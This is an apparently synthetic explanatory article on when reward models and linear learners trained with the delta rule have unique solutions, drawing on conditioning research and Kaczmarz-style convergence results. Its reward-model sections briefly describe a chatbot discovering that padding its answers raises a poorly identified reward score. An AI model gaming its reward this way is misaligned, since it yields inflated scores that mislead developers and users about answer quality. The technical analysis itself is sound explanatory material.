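# Identifiability of reward models learned from narrow or collinear preference data

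## Linear learners, reward models and what it means for a solution to be unique

A reward model is a function, usually a fine-tuned language model, that gives a response a score. Developers use one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect many such choices, fit the reward model to them, and train a chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This training relies on the scores even for kinds of response that no person ever compared.

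Two training runs can fit the same comparisons equally well and still learn different rewards. Identifiability concerns when they must learn the same one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts a broader version of this problem among the organising questions of deep learning theory: what implicit preference does the training algorithm impose on a network with more parameters than the data can determine? This is hard to answer for a large network, but for a linear learner it can be worked out by hand.

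### The delta rule

A linear learner describes each input by a list of numbers, its features, and keeps one weight for each feature. To predict, it multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as w·x. One training input, written as a vector x of feature values, is a pattern, and the value the learner ought to predict for it is the target t. The delta rule, also known as the least-mean-squares (LMS) or Widrow–Hoff rule, changes the weights after each example:

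w ← w + η(t − w·x)x

The bracket holds the prediction error, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Suppose there are two features, the weights start at (0, 0), the pattern (2, 1) has target 5, and η = 0.1. The prediction is 0 and the error is 5, so the rule adds 0.1 × 5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5) to the weights. The new prediction is 2.5, which halves the error. A second update on the same pattern adds (0.5, 0.25) and brings the prediction to 3.75. With more repetitions, the weights approach (2, 1), which predicts 5 exactly.

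The weights (0, 5) also predict 5 exactly. But on a new input (0, 1), the first set of weights predicts 1 and the second predicts 5.

Every weight update is a multiple of the input. Widrow and Lehr (1990) explain this design in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*. Of all the weight changes that would correct the error by a given amount, the one parallel to the input is the smallest, so on average it least disturbs what the learner already knows. If every input is orthogonal to some direction, the rule never changes the weights along that direction.

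### From a box of knobs to animal conditioning

Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff worked out the rule at Stanford in 1959. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes a machine, the Adaline, with a four-by-four array of toggle switches for the input and seventeen adjustable gains for the weights (one per switch, plus one on a constant input). The operator set a pattern on the switches, read the error off a meter, and changed all seventeen gains by the same amount, each in whichever direction reduced the error. Each change removed one seventeenth of the original error, so after the last one the meter showed the desired value. In the notation above, η was 1/17.

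In one experiment, Widrow and Hoff trained the machine on six patterns, versions of the letters T, G and F, with targets of +60, 0 and −60 on the dial. All gains started at zero. They presented the patterns in random order and, after every adjustment, added up the squared errors on all six. The name "least mean squares" came a little later. According to Widrow and Lehr, the rule had existed for several months as a way of reducing errors before anyone noticed that it follows the slope of the mean squared error downhill.

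In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation almost identical to the delta rule to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another. Their model gives each stimulus, such as a light or a tone, an associative strength. On each trial it adds up the strengths of all the stimuli present, compares the sum with what followed (a shock, for instance), and changes those strengths in proportion to the difference. If each stimulus is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the associative strengths are treated as weights, this is the delta rule, except that each stimulus can have its own learning rate. Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, call the two "nearly identical", a match they first pointed out in 1981. Dawson, in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, shows that the Rescorla–Wagner model and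 a perceptron, a close relative of the Adaline, can still predict different outcomes for the same conditioning experiment despite their formal equivalence.

Conditioning experiments show how data can leave a solution undetermined. Suppose a light alone has come to predict a shock, and the experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before the same shock. The light already predicts the shock, so the error is zero and the model learns nothing about the tone. Psychologists call this blocking. Without the first phase, the light and tone only ever occur together, and the trials determine the sum of their associative strengths but not how that sum is divided between them.

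### Span, rank and null space

The span of a set of patterns is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding them, and the rank is the number of independent directions in that span. The null space is the set of vectors v with v·x = 0 for every training pattern x, so adding v to the weights changes no prediction on the training data.

With two features, all of this can be drawn on a plane, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis. The weights that fit the pattern (2, 1) to the target 5 satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. They form a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5 and the horizontal axis at 2.5. The pattern itself can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, which meets this line at a right angle. Moving the weights in the direction of the arrow changes the prediction, while moving them along the line, in the direction (1, −2), keeps it at 5. So the span is the line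 through the origin along the arrow, the rank is 1, and the null space is the line through the origin along (1, −2).

A second pattern, (1, 1) with target 3, gives a second line, which crosses the first only at (2, 1). The rank is now 2, the null space contains only the zero vector, and exactly one weight vector fits both examples. If the second pattern had instead been (4, 2) with target 10, it would have given the same line as the first, and every weight vector on that line would still fit both examples.

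With d features and patterns of rank r, the null space has d − r dimensions, and adding any vector in it to a solution gives another solution that fits equally well. Widrow and Lehr record this in a footnote and treat a nonzero null space as rare, but they have in mind an endless stream of varied inputs. A fixed training set with fewer patterns than weights always has a nonzero null space. The six letters of the 1960 experiment could span at most six of the Adaline's seventeen directions, which left at least eleven in which the gains could have changed by any amount without affecting the readings on the training patterns.

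### Collinear features and dependent patterns

The training data can be written as a table with one row per pattern and one column per feature. Features are collinear when one column is a linear combination of other columns, and patterns are linearly dependent when one row is a linear combination of other rows. People often confuse these two conditions, which affect the solution differently.

Collinear features create a null space. A light and a tone that always occur together are collinear, so no amount of training on those trials can separate their weights.

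When input patterns are linearly dependent, a linear learner cannot fit every set of targets. For example, if one input is the sum of two others, the learner's prediction for it is the sum of its predictions for those two, whatever its weights. If the targets obey the same relation, they are consistent, meaning that some weight vector fits them exactly. Otherwise no weights fit exactly, though there may still be a single best compromise. With a constant learning rate and a fixed order of examples, however, the delta rule can settle into a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of weight values, instead of converging to that compromise.

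Four tiny data sets with two features show the possible combinations:

| Patterns | Features collinear? | Patterns dependent? | Weights with the smallest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | no | no | one vector, an exact fit for any targets |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | no | yes | one vector, exact only if the third target is the sum of the first two |
| (1, 1) | yes | no | infinitely many, all exact |
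| (1, 1), (2, 2) | yes | yes | infinitely many, exact only if the second target is twice the first |

Part of the confusion may come from square tables, where the rows are linearly dependent exactly when the columns are. A table with n rows, d columns and rank r has n − r independent relations among its rows and d − r among its columns, and these numbers are equal when n = d. Real training sets are seldom square. With ten thousand examples and four thousand features, the examples must be linearly dependent, but that alone doesn't determine whether the weights are unique.

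Features can also be nearly collinear. For example, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) with targets 2 and 2.01 have only one exact solution, the weights (1, 1). If the second target rises by 0.01, to 2.02, the only exact solution becomes (0, 2). The solution is unique in both cases, but a small error in one target has reduced the first weight to zero and doubled the second.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

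To collect comparisons, a developer takes a prompt, draws two or more responses from one or several language models, and asks an annotator which is better. Some developers ask for a ranking instead, and a ranking of four responses yields six pairs. In some projects, another language model replaces the annotator.

A reward model starts as a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model, called its base model. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that outputs a single number. This layer takes the features φ that the network computes for a prompt and response, often several thousand, and returns the reward r = w·φ. If the developer freezes the rest of the network, the reward model is a linear learner. Usually training changes the features too, and in that case the linear results are a guide and need to be checked by experiment.

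Annotators supply choices, and the model has to produce scores. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its probability of being chosen is about 73%. This rises to about 88% for a difference of 2 and about 95% for a difference of 3. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

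With a linear reward, r(A) − r(B) equals w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), so it depends on the responses only through their difference vector. This vector is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. It plays the role of the pattern x in the delta rule, and each training step on a single comparison moves the weights along it. Variation in a feature therefore matters only when the feature differs between the two responses being compared. Suppose one feature records the language of the response, and both responses to a prompt always use the language of the prompt. That feature is zero in every difference vector, however much it varies from prompt to prompt.

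Suppose a reward has two features, the number of correct steps in a solution and its length in hundreds of words. In every pair, one response has one more correct step and is a hundred words longer, and annotators choose it 73% of the time. The formula requires the two weights to add up to 1. The weights (1, 0) reward only correct steps, (0, 1) reward only length, and (3, −2) reward correct steps but penalise length. All three fit the comparisons equally well, but they give different predictions when a response is compared with a version that has 300 words of padding and no further correct steps. The probability that the padded version is chosen is 50% under the first set of weights, 95% under the second and about 0.25% under the third.

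### What "identifiable" means

A reward is identifiable if, under the assumed model, the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. This means that any two different rewards the model allows must imply different choice probabilities on at least one comparison the collection process can produce. In the example, the sum of the two weights is identifiable, but the individual weights are not.

Whether a solution is unique depends on the model assumed. If an analyst decides in advance that length does not matter and sets the second weight to zero, the same comparisons identify the first weight as 1. This solution is unique only because of the assumption, which may be false.

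How much a failure of identifiability matters depends on where the developer will use the reward. If correct steps and length always went together in the chatbot's answers too, it would not matter which of the three sets of weights the developer used. Coverage is the extent to which the training comparisons vary in the directions in which the reward will be used. In the example, coverage was poor once the chatbot could pad its answers, and a chatbot trained against the score has many chances to discover padding.

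Collinearity can also come from having too few samples. Suppose one comparison in a thousand sets a short correct solution against a long padded one, so that the distribution identifies both weights. A random sample of 200 comparisons will still contain no such pair about 82% of the time, and the two features will be collinear in that sample. A larger sample drawn the same way fixes this, but it doesn't help if the developer's collection process never produces such pairs.

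Two runs can also differ because optimisation is unfinished. In this case the data determine the solution, but training stopped before reaching it. Further training brings the runs together, whereas two runs at different points of a null space have nothing left to correct. Near-collinearity makes the two cases hard to tell apart in practice. On the patterns (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), with η = 0.25, the delta rule needs more than 80,000 passes through the data to halve the remaining error in the poorly covered direction. Two runs that stop after a thousand passes will still have nearly all of their initial difference in that direction, but almost no training error.

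## When the delta rule has one solution and when the starting weights decide

Two runs of the delta rule on the same examples can finish with different weights. For squared error, a few lines of algebra show when this happens and what weights each run reaches.

### Where batch training ends

The algebra is simplest for batch training, in which the learner works out its errors on all the patterns before it changes any weight. Let X be the table of training data, with the patterns as its rows, and let t now stand for the whole list of targets. The predictions are Xw and the errors are t − Xw. A batch update adds together the changes that the delta rule would make for each example:

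w ← w + ηXᵀ(t − Xw)

Xᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying it by the list of errors gives a sum of the patterns, each scaled by its error, so every update lies in the span of the patterns. Any weight vector splits in exactly one way into two perpendicular parts, one in the span and one in the null space. The updates change only the part in the span, so the part in the null space keeps its starting value.

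*Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) points out that if a loss depends on the weights only through the predictions, its gradient lies in the span of the data, so the null-space part of the weights stays fixed for a broad range of losses, not just squared error.

It remains to find out where the part in the span goes. Let w* be any weight vector with the smallest possible squared error. The update at w* is zero, because the error has no slope at its minimum. Subtracting w* from both sides of the update rule then gives

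w − w* ← (I − ηXᵀX)(w − w*)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The matrix XᵀX has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it does nothing but stretch. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue λ of that direction. It is zero for directions in the null space and positive for those in the span. Each update therefore multiplies the distance to w* along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. If λ is positive and η is below 2/λ, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and the distance shrinks to nothing. If λ is zero, the factor is 1 and the distance never changes.

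So if η is positive and less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the weights approach

w∞ = X⁺t + (I − X⁺X)w₀

where w₀ is the starting weight vector. X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, the matrix that turns a list of targets into the shortest of all the weight vectors with the smallest squared error. The product X⁺X projects a vector onto the span, and I − X⁺X projects it onto the null space. The term X⁺t therefore depends only on the data, and the other term is whatever part of the starting weights training could not reach. *Over-parametrized neural networks as under-determined linear systems* (2020) gives the same bound on the step size for a start at zero, where the limit is X⁺t alone.

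The eigenvalues of XᵀX, about 4 and 0.000025, also explain the slow training on the nearly collinear patterns (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). With η = 0.25, each batch update multiplies the distance in the poorly covered direction by about 0.999994, whereas a zero eigenvalue would make that factor exactly 1.

### When the limit is unique

The final weights are the same from every start exactly when the patterns span the whole weight space. In that case, the null space contains only the zero vector, X⁺X equals I, and the term with w₀ vanishes. Otherwise, the null space contains some nonzero vector v. Runs that start at w₀ and w₀ + v then end with weights that differ by exactly v and have the same training error.

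When the patterns don't span the whole space, w∞ is the best-fitting solution closest to the starting weights w₀. The difference between w₀ and w∞ lies in the span of the patterns, and the difference between w∞ and any other best-fitting solution lies in the null space. These differences are orthogonal, so by Pythagoras every other solution is farther from w₀. Starting at zero gives the solution with the smallest norm. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows that any start within the span of the patterns leads to the same solution.

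The claim that gradient descent favours small weights is accurate only for such starts. A random start usually has a large component outside the span. With 4,000 weights and 1,000 linearly independent patterns, on average three quarters of the squared length of a random start lies in the null space, and training leaves that part unchanged. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the random draw as setting the component that is not "seen" by the data, and counts the fact that gradient descent does not increase this component as a form of regularisation. The larger the random starting weights, the larger the component that remains after training. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, removes this dependence on the start. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a small penalty of this kind brings gradient descent close to the shortest solution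 from any start.

### One pattern and three starts

The smallest example has two features and one pattern, (1, 1), with target 1. Every update adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them never changes. The weights stop changing when their sum is 1.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
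| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | (2.5, −1.5) | 1 | 2.5 |

When the weights start at (0, 0), the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.5. When they start at (1, 0), the prediction is already correct, so the weights don't change. When they start at (3, −1), the prediction is 2, so both weights fall by 0.5, to (2.5, −1.5).

The formula gives the same answers. For this pattern, X⁺t is (0.5, 0.5), and I − X⁺X turns (3, −1) into (2, −2). Their sum is (2.5, −1.5). The largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is 2, so the weights converge to this solution for any positive η below 1. They reach it in one step with η = 0.5, while with η = 0.1 the error shrinks by a fifth at each step.

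All three runs fit the training pattern perfectly, so they have the same training error. Their predictions can differ only on new inputs that lie partly outside the span. The input (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which is in the span, and (0.5, −0.5), which is in the null space. The starting weights add their dot product with (0.5, −0.5) to the prediction for this input. Starting weights of (3, −1) add 2. All three runs predict 4 for the new input (4, 4), which lies entirely in the span.

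### Updating after every example

Widrow and Hoff's version of the delta rule updates the weights after each example instead of after the whole batch. With consistent targets, it provably reaches the same end point as the batch version.

Let w* be any weight vector that fits every example exactly. When the learner updates on a pattern x, the squared distance between w and w* changes by

−η(2 − η‖x‖²) × (error on x)²

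where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features of x. If η‖x‖² is below 2 for every pattern, this quantity is never positive. Each update then brings the weights closer to every exact solution at once, or leaves them where they are if the error is zero. A distance cannot fall below zero, so the reductions have a finite total and the errors must die away. As long as every pass includes every pattern, the errors on all the patterns go to zero together.

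Throughout, the weights have moved only by vectors in the span. Only one exact solution is reachable from w₀ in this way, because two of them would differ by a vector in both the span and the null space, and the only such vector is zero. That solution is w∞, the exact solution nearest to the start. The order of the examples does not affect it, and neither does the learning rate, provided that it is small enough and the same for all the weights. (Inconsistent targets or a separate rate for each weight would break the argument.)

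Numerical analysts call this procedure the Kaczmarz method, after Stefan Kaczmarz, who published a version of it in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. In his version η‖x‖² equals 1, so each update moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the current example. The Adaline's learning rate of 1/17 had the same effect, because its inputs were each +1 or −1, making ‖x‖² equal to 17.

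With two features, the weights that fit a pattern exactly form a line, and each update moves the current weights to the nearest point on that pattern's line. Take the patterns (1, 1) with target 3 and (2, 1) with target 5, which only the weights (2, 1) fit exactly. From (0, 0), an update on (1, 1) moves the weights to (1.5, 1.5), and an update on (2, 1) moves them to (1.7, 1.6). The next pass moves them to (1.55, 1.45) and then (1.73, 1.54). Each further pass removes a tenth of the remaining distance to (2, 1). With only one line, the weights would move to the point on it nearest their starting values and stay there.

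The limit formula has been known in this literature for decades. *Convergence rates of the Kaczmarz-Tanabe method for linear systems* (2022) credits Tanabe with proving that the Kaczmarz method converges to X⁺t plus the projection of the starting vector onto the null space. *On spectral properties and fast initial convergence of the Kaczmarz method* (2026) considers the version with a step-size factor ω between 0 and 2, and notes that ω affects the path but not the solution. In the delta rule, η‖x‖² corresponds to ω. It varies with pattern length, which the distance argument allows.

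"Small enough" can be very small when there are many features, because ‖x‖² grows with their number. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) computes the largest stable step for random inputs. With a thousand uncorrelated features of equal variance, the limit for example-by-example updates is about a thousand times lower than the limit for gradient descent on the average error.

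### Blocking is dependence on the start

The psychologist Leon Kamin reported blocking in the late 1960s. An animal first learns to expect a shock after the light. The light and tone then precede the shock together, but the animal shows little fear of the tone afterwards. A control animal that receives only this compound phase does learn to fear the tone. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* stresses that animals can learn different amounts about the added stimulus even when it accompanies the shock equally often, so the number of pairings cannot be the whole explanation.

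In the Rescorla–Wagner model, this is the (1, 1) example again. The two features record the light and the tone, and the shock is a target of 1. During the compound phase, both animals receive the pattern (1, 1) with target 1. The control animal's weights start that phase at (0, 0) and end at (0.5, 0.5), if the light and tone have the same learning rate. The pretrained animal's weights start at (1, 0) and stay there. When the tone is then presented alone, the model predicts 0.5 for the control animal and 0 for the pretrained one. The compound trials were identical, so the whole difference comes from the weights the animals had when those trials began.

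If pretraining stops when the light's weight is only 0.8, the compound phase starts with an error of 0.2 and ends with weights of 0.9 for the light and 0.1 for the added cue. This fits the simulations in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, where small remaining errors slightly change the added cue's strength.

Two experiments show the difference between a training phase that leaves a null space and one that does not. In overexpectation, the experimenter first pairs the light and the tone separately with a shock, which brings the weights to (1, 1), and then presents both together with a single shock. The model now predicts 2, so both weights fall to 0.5. In conditioned inhibition, the light alone precedes a shock but the light and tone together do not, and the two kinds of trial alternate. The patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1) span the plane, so the weights approach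 (1, −1) whatever weights earlier training left.

The trials of a blocking experiment also span the plane if we pool the two phases. The patterns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), both with target 1, and only the weights (1, 0) fit them both. If the experimenter had mixed the two kinds of trial throughout, any starting weights would have led to (1, 0). The starting weights matter in the compound phase because the light no longer appears alone.

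Reversing the phases makes this clearer. Compound trials first take the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Light-only trials then raise the light's weight to 1 and leave the tone's at 0.5, so the weights no longer fit the compound trials, predicting 1.5 instead of 1. *Dynamical Causal Learning* (Danks, Griffiths and Tenenbaum) describes the Rescorla–Wagner model's prediction for this reversed design, known as backward blocking, as a serious flaw. The model predicts that people will rate the second cue as moderately causal, but they rate it as non-causal, which agrees with the pooled solution. One repair is an augmented version of the model that also changes the strengths of absent cues, so that later light-only trials can reduce the strength of the tone.

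### What Danks and Yuille proved

In many causal learning experiments, the outcome is partly random. If a cause produces its effect on three trials in four, for example, no set of weights predicts every trial. With a constant learning rate the weights keep fluctuating, so theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of weights at which the average change is zero.

Danks (2003), in *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, compared these equilibria with the conditional contrast, a statistical measure of causal strength. For a tone, the contrast is the probability of a shock with the tone minus the probability without it, with every other cue held in the same state. A tone can have several contrasts, such as one with the light on and one with it off, and a contrast is undefined if the trials it requires never occur. The theory based on this measure makes a prediction for a cue only if at least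 one contrast is defined and all the defined ones agree. As Danks and colleagues summarise the result, the Rescorla–Wagner model converges to the conditional contrast in exactly the situations where the theory makes a prediction.

A cue's contrast is defined only if the data include two patterns that differ in that cue alone. Subtracting one pattern from the other gives a vector with 1 for that cue and 0 for the rest. This vector is in the span of the patterns, so the data determine the cue's weight whatever the starting weights. When the light and tone always occur together, no such pair exists for either cue, so both contrasts are undefined and the two learned weights depend on their starting values.

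However, the weights can be unique even where the contrasts are undefined. Suppose three cues appear only in pairs: light with tone, tone with buzzer, and light with buzzer. No two of these patterns differ in only one cue, so the theory makes no prediction for any of the three cues. But the patterns are linearly independent, so the Rescorla–Wagner model has a single equilibrium. The agreement Danks proved therefore covers only some of the cases in which the starting weights do not matter.

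Yuille (2005), in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*, studied a wider family of rules. In these, the change in each weight is a linear function of all the current weights, with coefficients that depend on which causes and effects occur on the trial. If trials are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average weights have a unique equilibrium whenever the matrix of average coefficients is invertible. For the ordinary rule with two causes, this fails only if

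P(both causes)² = P(cause 1) × P(cause 2)

and that equality requires the causes to occur always together, or one of them never to occur. When the matrix is not invertible, Yuille (2011), in *Augmented Rescorla-Wagner and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, observes that combinations of weights along its zero eigenvectors remain fixed while the remaining combinations converge. This extends the null-space result to random outcomes, though only for the average of the weights. A blocking experiment does not draw its trials from one fixed distribution, and Yuille suggests applying the convergence results to each phase in turn.

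Whether the weights have a unique solution depends on the learning rule as well as the data. One variant of the delta rule updates a cause's weight only on trials where that cause occurs without the other, so its solution is unique only if each cause sometimes occurs alone. Suppose one cause is a constant background and the other is present only on some trials. The ordinary rule determines both weights from such data, but the variant never updates the second weight, which keeps its starting value. Yuille also notes that the variant cannot explain blocking, since it learns nothing on trials where both causes occur.

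Adding features has a similar drawback, because the data must then include more combinations of causes to give a unique solution. Yuille proposes giving the learner extra weights for combinations of causes, so that it can represent effects that do not simply add up, and recommends using the full set because the learner cannot know in advance which model generated the data. With two causes, the full set has four weights: a constant, one for each cause, and one for both together. The determinant that decides uniqueness is then the product of the frequencies of the four possible trial types (neither cause, either one alone, or both), so all four must occur. With ten causes, the full set has 1,024 weights, and the data must include all 1,024 combinations.

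Even when the weights are unique, the quantity of interest may have to be calculated from them. Suppose a background cause produces an effect with probability 0.5, and a drug independently produces it with probability 0.4. The drug then raises the overall probability from 0.5 to 0.7. A linear learner finds the weights 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 0.5, the proportion of cases in which the background cause fails, gives the drug's power, 0.4. If the background cause always produces the effect, the drug's weight is 0 whatever its power, so its power can't be determined from such data.

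### Are linearly independent patterns enough?

Textbooks sometimes give a different condition for uniqueness. Reed and Marks (1999) write in *Neural Smithing* that if the input patterns are linearly independent, "the weights will converge to unique values", and that otherwise the corrections will oscillate unless the learning rate decreases over time.

The single pattern (1, 1) is a counterexample to the uniqueness claim. One nonzero pattern is always linearly independent, yet the three starts above led to three different solutions. Independence instead guarantees an exact fit. If n patterns are independent, X has rank n, so the predictions Xw can match any n targets. Reed and Marks also correctly say in the same passage that the learner will reproduce every stored target as long as the patterns are linearly independent.

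Patterns can be linearly independent only if there are no more patterns than weights, and they can span the weight space only if there are at least as many. Linearly independent patterns therefore give a unique solution only when their number equals the number of weights. The Adaline's six letters were too few for this, even if they were independent, so other weights would have fit them equally well. Repeated runs from zero would not have revealed this, because the limit is unique for a fixed start. That may be the uniqueness the textbook refers to.

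The claim about lasting oscillation also holds only when the targets are inconsistent. The patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are linearly dependent, but with targets 1, 2 and 3 the delta rule settles at the weights (1, 2) with a constant learning rate, because the targets are consistent and the distance argument applies.

Linear independence is the right condition for one version of the delta rule. Aguirre (2026), in *Asymptotic values of solutions to a periodic linear difference equation*, analyses models of conditioning that keep one weight for each trained stimulus instead of one for each feature. Such a model predicts by multiplying each weight by the similarity between its stimulus and the current one, then adding the results. Training on a stimulus changes only that stimulus's weight. Aguirre proves that when the training repeats in a fixed order and the matrix of similarities is invertible,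 the weights approach the same limit whatever their starting values, and every prediction reaches its target.

If similarity is the dot product of two patterns, this model is the delta rule with weights stored per stimulus instead of per feature, and the similarity table is invertible exactly when the patterns are linearly independent. The feature weights are always a weighted sum of trained patterns, so they have no null-space component that could depend on the starting weights. Aguirre shows that if the table is not invertible, the stimulus weights may fail to converge, although the predictions at the end of each training block still do. Changing the stimulus weights along the table's null space alters no prediction, even for new stimuli, whereas changing feature weights along the null space of X can alter the prediction for any input outside the span of the trained patterns.

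## How the learning rate enters the solution

So far the learning rate has affected how fast the weights move, but not where they end up. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a wide class of losses and any batch size. The result requires consistent targets, a single rate for all the weights, and training that runs until the errors are gone. When one of these conditions fails, the final weights can depend on the learning rate.

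### Targets that no weights can fit

Suppose a learner has a single weight and a constant input of 1, and its target alternates between 1 and 0. No weight fits both examples, and 0.5 gives the smallest squared error. Under batch training, the two errors at 0.5 cancel, so the weight stays there. A learner that updates after each example doesn't sum the errors, so from 0.5 the example with target 1 pushes the weight up, and the example with target 0 then pushes it down.

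An update on target 1 changes the weight from w to (1 − η)w + η, and an update on target 0 changes it to (1 − η)w. If w is the weight just after target 1, it returns to the same value one pass later when

w = (1 − η)²w + η

which gives w = 1/(2 − η). The next update takes it to (1 − η)/(2 − η). These two values form a limit cycle. From any start, each pass multiplies the distance to the cycle by (1 − η)², so the starting weight has no lasting effect, but the learning rate does.

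| Learning rate | Weight after target 1 | Weight after target 0 | Squared error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.000013 |

For small rates, the distance from 0.5 is roughly proportional to η. The extra squared error is roughly proportional to η², because the error curve is flat at its minimum. A run that stops at the end of a pass is also biased toward whichever example came last. At η = 0.5, it finishes at 0.333 in the order above and at 0.667 in the reverse order.

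The same thing happens with many weights and many examples. Bertsekas (2015), in *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization*, calls it "a peculiar form of convergence". The weights recorded after the first example of each pass approach one limit, those recorded after the second approach another, and so on through the pass. In 2000, people still commonly believed that the example-by-example rule, known as the Widrow–Hoff rule, converges to a point. *LMS learning algorithms* (2000) lists this as a misconception and concludes that, with a fixed set of samples, the rule in general converges only to a limit cycle. If the targets are consistent, the cycle shrinks to a single point.

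*A New Class of Incremental Gradient Methods for Least Squares Problems* (Bertsekas, 1997) uses a one-weight problem to show why an update rule that cycles can still be useful. Each example has its own ideal weight, its target divided by its input. While the current weight lies outside the range of these ideal weights, every example pushes it in the same direction, and one pass of separate updates makes about as much progress as as many batch updates as there are examples. Inside the range, the examples push it in different directions and it begins to cycle. Bertsekas also proves that if the least-squares solution is unique, the weights at the end of each pass approach a limit that depends on the learning rate, and that this limit tends to the least-squares solution as the rate goes to zero.

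Averaging the weight over the cycle does not generally recover the least-squares solution. It does in the example above, where the average is exactly 0.5, but only because the two inputs are equal. If the second input is 2 instead of 1 and its target is still 0, the least-squares weight is 0.2, but at η = 0.1 the weight alternates between 0.217 and 0.130, with an average of 0.174.

If the examples arrive in random order, the weights do not settle into a cycle. Mukherjee and Fine, in *Asymptotics of Gradient-based Neural Network Training Algorithms*, study networks trained with a fixed rate and no batching. For a single weight, they prove that its values approach a fixed probability distribution, which in general is not a bell curve. In the example with targets 1 and 0, if each target is an independent coin toss and η = 0.5, the weight ends up equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.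 At η = 0.1 its standard deviation is about 0.115, more than four times the 0.026 of the fixed-order cycle. Lowering the rate also reduces the spread less than it does in the fixed-order cycle, because the random spread shrinks with the square root of η.

### Shrinking the rate

Teuvo Kohonen showed that with a small fixed learning rate, some subsequences of the weights converge to values close to the best ones. Luo (1991) builds on this result in *On the Convergence of the LMS Algorithm with Adaptive Learning Rate*, proving that the whole sequence converges to the best weights if the rate decreases in a suitable way. The number of passes needed to come within ε of them then grows no faster than 1/ε, whereas with a fixed rate it grows at least as fast as (1/ε) log(1/ε).

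The extra logarithm arises because a fixed learning rate must be roughly as small as ε for the cycle to fit inside the tolerance, and at that rate the learner takes a long time to move away from its start.

In the one-weight example, if the rate is 1/k at the k-th update, the weight is the average of all the targets so far. It equals 0.5 after every complete pass, and after 250 passes it stays within 0.001 of 0.5 in the middle of a pass too. With a fixed rate and a start at zero, it takes roughly 1,180 passes for the weight to stay that close, even at the best rate of about 0.0036.

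Learning can also stop short of the solution if the rate shrinks too quickly. Bertsekas's 1997 proof requires the rates to go to zero while their sum grows without limit. Suppose a learner has one weight, which starts at 0, and one example, with input 1 and target 1. If the rate is 0.5 at the first update and halves each time after that, the weight approaches 0.711 instead of 1, even though the target is consistent and the solution is unique.

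In practice, people usually keep the rate constant or reduce it to a small positive value at which the remaining oscillation no longer matters, as Bertsekas notes in the later survey.

### A demonstration with both kinds of dependence

MathWorks' *Linearly Dependent Problem* (2002), a MATLAB demonstration, trains a linear learner on three patterns, (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), with targets 0.5, 1 and −1. The middle pattern is the average of the other two, but its target is 1, whereas the average of theirs is −0.25, so no linear learner can fit all three exactly. The mean squared error falls from 0.75 to 0.435 after 100 passes, 0.366 after 200 and 0.34742 after 500, when training stops without reaching the goal of 0.001. The trained learner returns 0.8971 for the first pattern instead of 0.5.

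The error stalls because it has nearly reached its minimum. This is not a limit cycle, because the printout shows that the program trains in batches, and batch training with a stable learning rate does not cycle. The best linear predictions for the three patterns are 0.917, 0.167 and −0.583, and their mean squared error is 0.3472, which no learning rate could have lowered.

Updating after every pattern would have made the predictions cycle around those values. At η = 0.01, the predictions at the end of each pass would settle at 0.992, 0.129 and −0.734, with a mean squared error of 0.357.

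The demonstration has a second defect, which its title does not mention. The learner also has a bias, a weight on a constant feature that always equals 1. In all three patterns, the second number is the first plus 3, so it equals the first feature plus three times the constant. The features are therefore collinear, and the best weights are not unique. Three sets of weights, each with the same error of 0.3472, show how much room this leaves:

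| Weight on first number | Weight on second number | Bias | Prediction for the new input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.92 |
| 0 | −0.75 | 3.92 | 3.17 |
| −1.14 | 0.39 | 0.51 | −0.24 |

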